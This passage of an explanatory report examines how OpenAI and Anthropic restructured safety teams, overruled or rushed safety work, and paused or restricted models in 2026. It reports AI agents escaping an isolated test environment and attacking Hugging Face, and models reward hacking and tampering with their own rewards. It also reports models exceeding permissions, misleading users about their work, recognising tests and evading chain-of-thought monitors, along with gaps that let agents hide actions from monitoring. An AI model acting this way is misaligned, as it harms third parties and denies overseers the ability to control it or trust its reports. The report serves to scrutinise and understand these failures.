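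The Financial Times then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper said the company had split the team's duties among existing groups, with different groups handling cybersecurity and biology. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

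OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its original story and said it understood that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change to the team, but did not say how it knew. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) repeats the company's denial, so it is not independent confirmation. Constantin notes that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

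Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI divided responsibility by subject and gave each subject to a senior person. They disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. The dispute is partly about what "team" means, but it would help settle it to know whether the staff spend most of their time on preparedness, whether they share a budget, and whether anyone is assigned to compare the risks across subjects and write one overall assessment. OpenAI did not address these points in its statement.

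Constantin's conclusion that "no single team now holds the whole picture" goes further than the agreed facts. Jain should see all the results, since the leaders report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems and can give the overall picture only part of her attention. The people who test for catastrophic risks now ultimately answer to Jain's manager, who is responsible for research as well as safety.

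### Inside the development teams or separate from them?

Chen defended the merger in his memo, writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued similarly for bringing research, safety, security and model development closer together.

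The best argument for the merger, as for the closure of Superalignment, is that safety staff would see a model early. If they first examine it shortly before launch, they may find a serious fault too late to correct it. Retraining would be expensive, and executives would be tempted to accept the fault or cover it with a filter. Weeks earlier, developers could still change the training data or the rewards at little expense. Safety researchers inside the development team would also know more about how the model was made and where its tests are likely to fail.

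One episode from the same month supports this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some employees used a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. But it published the account only ten days after Wired reported the merger, so most of the work probably came before the new structure and cannot be credited to it.

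Critics of the merger, whose case The Next Web summarises, argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Suppose a tester finds a problem two days before a launch that her manager has promised to deliver. The manager has a reason to call the evidence inconclusive, and the disagreement may never reach anyone higher up. The head of a separate team could take the same finding to the chief executive without first persuading the people who want to launch the product.

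Putting safety specialists in separate groups may make risks that cross subjects easier to miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's models used hacking skills during a cybersecurity evaluation, but also communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their tasks. A cybersecurity specialist might treat this mainly as a sign of ability, and an alignment researcher mainly as a sign of disobedience, but the danger came from the combination of the two.

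Having a distinct team did not prevent that attack, though. According to the Financial Times's chronology, Scandinaro was still in his post when the first warning signs appeared in late June. Separate teams also did not necessarily share what they knew. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures at OpenAI had been "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This is an argument for the closer coordination Chen said he wanted.

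A company could place safety researchers in development teams but have them report to someone who isn't responsible for launches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises Altman directly, provides part of this arrangement. But the group depends on experienced people, and Agarwal, its chair in 2025, left the company in July 2026, though her one-year term may already have ended.

To judge which side is right, it would help to know when someone first raised each serious problem, what that person recommended, and what managers did. Counting postponed launches would not tell us, because last-minute delays will become rarer whether safety staff in development teams fix problems early or have stopped objecting. If integration works, staff should raise problems earlier in training, and fewer should come as a surprise during internal use or after release. If the critics are right, written objections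 should become rarer while late surprises remain as common as before. OpenAI could check much of this from its own records, but outsiders would need access to them.

### Testing and published reports after the changes

The clearest signs of weaker safety practice came in April 2025, six months after AGI Readiness closed and within weeks of Candela's departure from Preparedness. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The company also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that normally accompanies a launch. Earlier, it had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing its safety report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's revised Preparedness Framework overall but pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of models trained to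 do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that it was not "very fair" to say testing had shrunk. The company said GPT-4.1 needed no separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

Even if the criticisms were correct, the reorganisations may not have caused the problems. The decline in testing time from months to days probably began before Candela left. AGI Readiness was mainly an advisory team, so its closure would have had little direct effect on how long testers worked on a model. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report at the time. Competition to release models quickly could explain the changes at both companies, and perhaps why OpenAI kept rearranging its safety staff.

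There is even less reason to expect that closing Mission Alignment changed how OpenAI tests its models, since the team's work of promoting the company's mission did not involve testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that, around that time, OpenAI disclosed that a new coding model had been rated "high" risk in cybersecurity. The company was still publishing test results that could oblige it to add safeguards.

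OpenAI published more about its failures after July 2026. On 26 August it released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two independent research organisations published their own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Forlini also notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. The reports are not evidence that the reorganisation made OpenAI more open, because an attack on another company would have created strong pressure for a public explanation under any management structure. A fairer test would compare launches unconnected with the attack, before and after July 2026, on how long testers had with each model and whether OpenAI published a full system card on launch day.

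## When did company leaders overrule safety staff or cut their work short?

An executive may hear a safety objection to an AI launch and go ahead anyway, testers may get too little time to find out whether there are problems, or a warning may never reach the person who could act on it. These failures need different remedies, because giving a safety team more authority doesn't help when nobody passes on the warning.

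Four episodes at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 involved overruled objections or safety work cut short. The people who objected were not always safety researchers, and in one episode Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, made the decision.

| Episode | Who objected, and how | Who decided | What followed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | An employee, privately to a director | Microsoft | Directors lost trust in Altman | Former directors and staff; Microsoft's later confirmation |
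| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | Sutskever, in memos to three directors | The board, which then gave way to staff and investors | Altman returned and three directors lost their seats | Sworn testimony |
| Testing of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Testers, in complaints inside the company | OpenAI's leaders, who set the launch date | OpenAI launched on time and promised longer tests | Anonymous staff; partial confirmation by OpenAI |
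| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers, in the pre-launch review | OpenAI, which names nobody | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its rules | OpenAI's own admission |

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment, and that they used this procedure for GPT-4.

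In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. The users did not know, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz. Microsoft decided to run the test, and the dispute at OpenAI was about what its directors heard afterwards. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman never mentioned the test during many hours of briefings. After a board meeting in December 2022, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

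At the same meeting, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features planned for GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert, asked for documentation of the approvals. The panel had approved only one of three features, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Farrow and Marantz write that the unapproved features included one that let users train the model further for their own tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

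The directors learned of one lapse from a chance conversation and of the other because Toner asked for paperwork. The joint board's reviews could not restrain a company that skipped one unless somebody told the people with power over that company.

The evidence that the test took place is fairly good. Semafor quotes a Microsoft statement from February 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". A Microsoft spokesman later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. Microsoft had little reason to reverse its denial unless the tests had in fact used GPT-4.

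It is less clear whether Microsoft overrode an objection. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that OpenAI's leaders did not know about it at the time. If both are true, the advice must have come from less senior staff. Farrow and Marantz say neither this lapse nor the unapproved features caused a security crisis.

Microsoft reportedly did reject a warning soon afterwards. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's team urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly, because the chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft launched it in February 2023. Within days users were getting insulting, dishonest and sulky replies, and Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. The warning proved right, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give it, because ChatGPT competed for the same users.

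### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The Indian test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The board, which then had six members, governed a nonprofit and had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success.

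Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, made the most detailed objections. That autumn he sent the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a 52-page memo about Altman and a similar memo about Greg Brockman. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he got most of them from Mira Murati. He sent the memos as disappearing messages because he feared a leak. He kept them from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

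The board voted on 16 November to remove Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. In public it said only that he had not been consistently candid.

#### How far was safety the cause?

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, as Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo. When Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

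It is uncertain whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review before its release. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released it without one, Piedmont Exedra reports. But Sutskever, who had put the accusation in his memo, testified that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati and never asked Kwon, and said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His testimony is therefore good evidence that Murati believed Altman had misled her, but it does little to show that the model was released without review.

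Safety staff had also complained to the board about OpenAI's direction. After the release of GPT-4, Leike emailed directors that the company was putting products and revenue first, capabilities and scaling second, and alignment and safety third. Sutskever believed AGI was close and told another director that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button".

Similar distrust had arisen in 2019, when Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for a $1 billion investment deal with Microsoft. The first was to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and would help that project instead. Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought betrayed most of the charter. By his account,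 Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei had to read it aloud. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution.

But much of the case against Altman was about management. The memos accused him of telling executives conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley testified that Altman had fostered a culture of lying. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his tendency, especially early in his career, to be "too much of a conflict avoider".

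Most plausibly, the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him and found that intolerable in someone they thought might soon control an extremely dangerous technology. Some of the statements they doubted were about safety reviews. But there is no sign that they acted to stop a particular model, or that a safety team had asked them to.

#### Why the board gave way

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed him. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to close a deal that would have let employees sell shares worth millions, but suspended it until he returned. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave.

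The letter is a poor guide to what staff thought about safety, because many signatories had money at stake and some who hesitated received imploring calls from colleagues. Others feared that the company would collapse. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Even Murati and Sutskever signed. Fortune reports that Sutskever said he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

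According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the directors that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever disagreed with her. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he opposed it while the others were more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

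Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and the Superalignment team lost its strongest advocate for compute. The board formally had the final say over Altman as chief executive, but employees and investors could do the company so much harm if he stayed away that most of the directors who had removed him had to leave instead. Sutskever later said that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. A slower process might have produced better evidence and a fuller public explanation, but it would not have removed the staff's financial reasons for wanting Altman back.

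#### The outside review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman could stay. The company published a summary of about 800 words acknowledging a "breakdown in trust". The investigators produced no written report and briefed two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, orally.

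Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Taylor called it thorough and independent, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of either new director. The finding about trust agrees with Toner's account of the dismissal. But without a report, outsiders cannot tell what the investigators concluded about GPT-4 Turbo or the Indian test, or whether they examined either matter closely.

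The later sworn testimony is more useful, although the witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats. Sutskever now runs a competitor, but he also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to damage it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI launched GPT-4o. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, but testers had only one week to evaluate the model for catastrophic risk, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and they invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

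Employees complained internally about the schedule. The test was rushed, but it is not public whether anyone asked Altman to postpone the launch, so leaders may not have rejected a warning.

A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He said this was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

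The fallback plan was sensible because OpenAI could have acted on bad test results without missing its launch date, so managers would have had less reason to dismiss them. But the plan could work only if the testers found the danger within a week, and a short test is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future. The Preparedness representative said of the schedule, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

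The critics and the company agree that the tests took a week, but disagree about whether that was enough. Even the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass, so the rush probably did little harm this time. Making a habit of rushing tests is dangerous because a company cannot know before testing which model will fail. If the Financial Times was right about the shorter testing times of April 2025, which OpenAI disputed, the promise of more time did not last.

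### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions.

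In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

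An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

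OpenAI then put the update through its usual review. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

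OpenAI also asked experienced model designers to talk to the model, an informal step it calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update based on these impressions alone, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. It now says "this was the wrong call".

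The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human checks (Willison, 2025). His criticism is fair, but the testers' warning was vague, and a manager who stopped every launch because a few testers felt uneasy would stop many harmless ones. OpenAI could have used a sycophancy test to check whether the testers' unease had a serious cause. Training may not have been the whole problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects (quoted in Georgetown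 Law's *Tech Brief*).

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, which it had not done in April. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and might let volunteers try some models earlier.

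This is the best documented of the four cases because OpenAI itself describes the warning, the decision and the error. It does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or how strongly they pressed them. The new rule is a real concession to the people who test models by hand, but OpenAI made it only after a public failure. The promise alone does not show that the rule has since blocked a launch.

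### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

These arguments at OpenAI became public largely because its board fired the chief executive, a cofounder sued the company and staff talked to reporters. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff more often than leaders elsewhere did. TechCrunch reports that Campbell, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

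Anthropic admitted in 2024 to late and incomplete evaluations, which partly resemble the GPT-4o tests but don't by themselves show that a leader overruled anyone. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report doesn't show this either, because it leaves open whether anyone at Google DeepMind had asked for more time. Leike claimed in his 2023 email to OpenAI's board that companies like Google were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems", but he was describing a competitor from the outside to criticise the example OpenAI was setting.

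## When have safety findings delayed, restricted or stopped a model?

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. OpenAI also spent months testing GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023, although Microsoft tried it in India during that time. Anthropic says it held back an early version of its model Claude in 2022.

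OpenAI based its GPT-2 decision on a forecast of misuse. Most of the decisions made in 2026 followed something a model had already done, so it matters who noticed the problem first. A company's safety work probably had some effect if its own staff found the problem and the company then changed its plans. If the company acted only after an outsider raised the alarm, either its staff had missed the problem or nobody had acted on what they saw.

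### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before these behaviors developed and changed the training environments (the practice tasks and scoring rules) that had taught them.

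By spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to the environments for its production models for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of those environments for faults and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them.

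The same month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Much of the effort was ordinary computer security, but the security team gave the company's growing internal use of autonomous AI systems as one reason for it.

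Anthropic's staff found these problems before any public incident. But the company described them on 31 August, when it was explaining later failures and had reason to show that it had been careful. It also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training too long.

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group instead of releasing it to the public, citing its ability to find security flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, was sceptical. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she points out that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools or say how often it reported flaws that weren't there. She argues that withholding the model served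 the company's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims. Ajder, another commentator quoted in the piece, thought the claims were substantial.

Khlaaf's criticism is a good reason to doubt how dangerous the model was, but Anthropic did restrict it and lost sales as a result. Anthropic still limits access. The public can use Claude Fable 5, released in June with safeguards against misuse for hacking, while selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

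### OpenAI's long-horizon model and the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, OpenAI suspended internal use of its model for long tasks until the company had new tests and monitoring. Here too, employees were the first to notice the faults, after OpenAI gave them the model but before customers got it.

In the same month that OpenAI published its account of that suspension, it learned from another company that it had lost control of some of its models. It had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face concluded that they were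 trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company said no other customer-facing models, data or applications were affected. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

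However, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, including suspicious activity on 27 June and a server crash on 4 July. They let the evaluation continue after the suspicious activity. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, reports that OpenAI admitted it had left its chain-of-thought monitors off because it had underestimated the models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that tests OpenAI ran afterwards indicate the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had adequate defences but did not use them in its own research. Testers have good reason to use a model that rarely refuses, but that doesn't explain why the monitoring was off, since a company can monitor a model while testing its abilities.

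### The pauses of July and August

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some work on its next model, Astra. The pause mainly covered reinforcement learning for models the company intended to release. TIME reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.

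After the two weeks, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. If that hold began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role in the attack, it lasted a little over five weeks. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

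The attack best explains the two-week pause, since much of what OpenAI fixed in that time was the isolation and monitoring that had failed. Astra had not taken part in the attack, but OpenAI's tests suggested that it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Those tests are a second explanation for the longer hold, because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have held the run back for as long because of the test results alone.

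Anthropic's pause also began with news from outside the company. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate its own models in July. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The evaluations ran in another organisation's test environment, which should not have been connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

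Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones too. It also stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built an automated classifier to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier.

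Anthropic's investigators found the three incidents themselves, but they looked because a competitor had admitted to a failure. The company acknowledges that its earlier security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It monitored some of the riskiest evaluations in real time, but mostly it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Although the incidents happened during evaluations, Anthropic also paused training because it suspected that faulty training environments had helped cause the behaviour. To test this, researchers trained a model in the class of Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. They then put it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios, partly based on that summer's incidents. A second model imitated the results of its actions so that it could not harm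 anything real.

The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than both the same model before this training and the public Claude models that Anthropic tested.

This experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous in other ways, which supports checking the environments before reusing them. It is weaker evidence about what caused the actual incidents, because the researchers deliberately concentrated bad environments in one model's training. Training for Anthropic's production models includes only the few that get through its filters. Anthropic says cheating in training is unlikely to be the only cause of the incidents.

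### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

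Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Benchmark problems can leak into training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In tests led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

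OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to give more people access later, for defensive use, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for everyone else had stronger safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

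OpenAI's capability testers clearly influenced this decision, since the company says their results led it to the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards. The rating is somewhat credible because it limited what OpenAI could sell, but it was also good publicity for a powerful model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he believes the company has reached AGI.

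The evidence that Astra was safe to release is less convincing than the evidence that it was capable. OpenAI tested whether a model would attack security systems instead of solving its task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already very good at recognising tests, sometimes without showing it. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra went beyond its assigned task in some simulated tests, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

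### The September pause

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This time no outside organisation is known to have reported the problem first, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. Eleven days later, on 1 October, it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

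In the meantime, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded and found previously unknown security flaws, including one in widely used data compression software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and told the software's maintainers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder one.

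On 22 October two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported further problems they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI's internal systems had several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

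An 11-day pause can be long enough to repair a test environment, but it does little to slow AI development. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that short pauses will matter little if OpenAI can train most of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, within a week. A company that can train models that quickly soon makes up the lost time.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, while training was still paused, OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did not stay within its permissions reliably enough and fell short in how it reported its work to users.

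According to Origo, which draws on reports by Wired and Ars Technica, OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. Origo also reports that the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission during one task, and that it was more likely to mislead users about what it had or had not done. The persistence that made the model more useful may have been part of the problem, since an agent that keeps trying after a refusal may also try things it has no permission to do.

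This is the best example from 2026 of safety tests stopping a release. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, gave a specific reason, and never released the model to customers. Outside pressure may have made the decision easier. OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation that month, so releasing a model with known faults in honesty and obedience would have been much riskier for the company than a year earlier.

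On 17 November OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI may still use the base of GPT-6.1 to train other models, and much of the money it spent on the model may therefore not be lost.

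The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a fault similar to one of those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. According to the system card passages quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI was willing to release GPT-6.2 even though it reported on its own work less completely than GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1.

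### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation the day before GPT-6.2 came out. In the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation.

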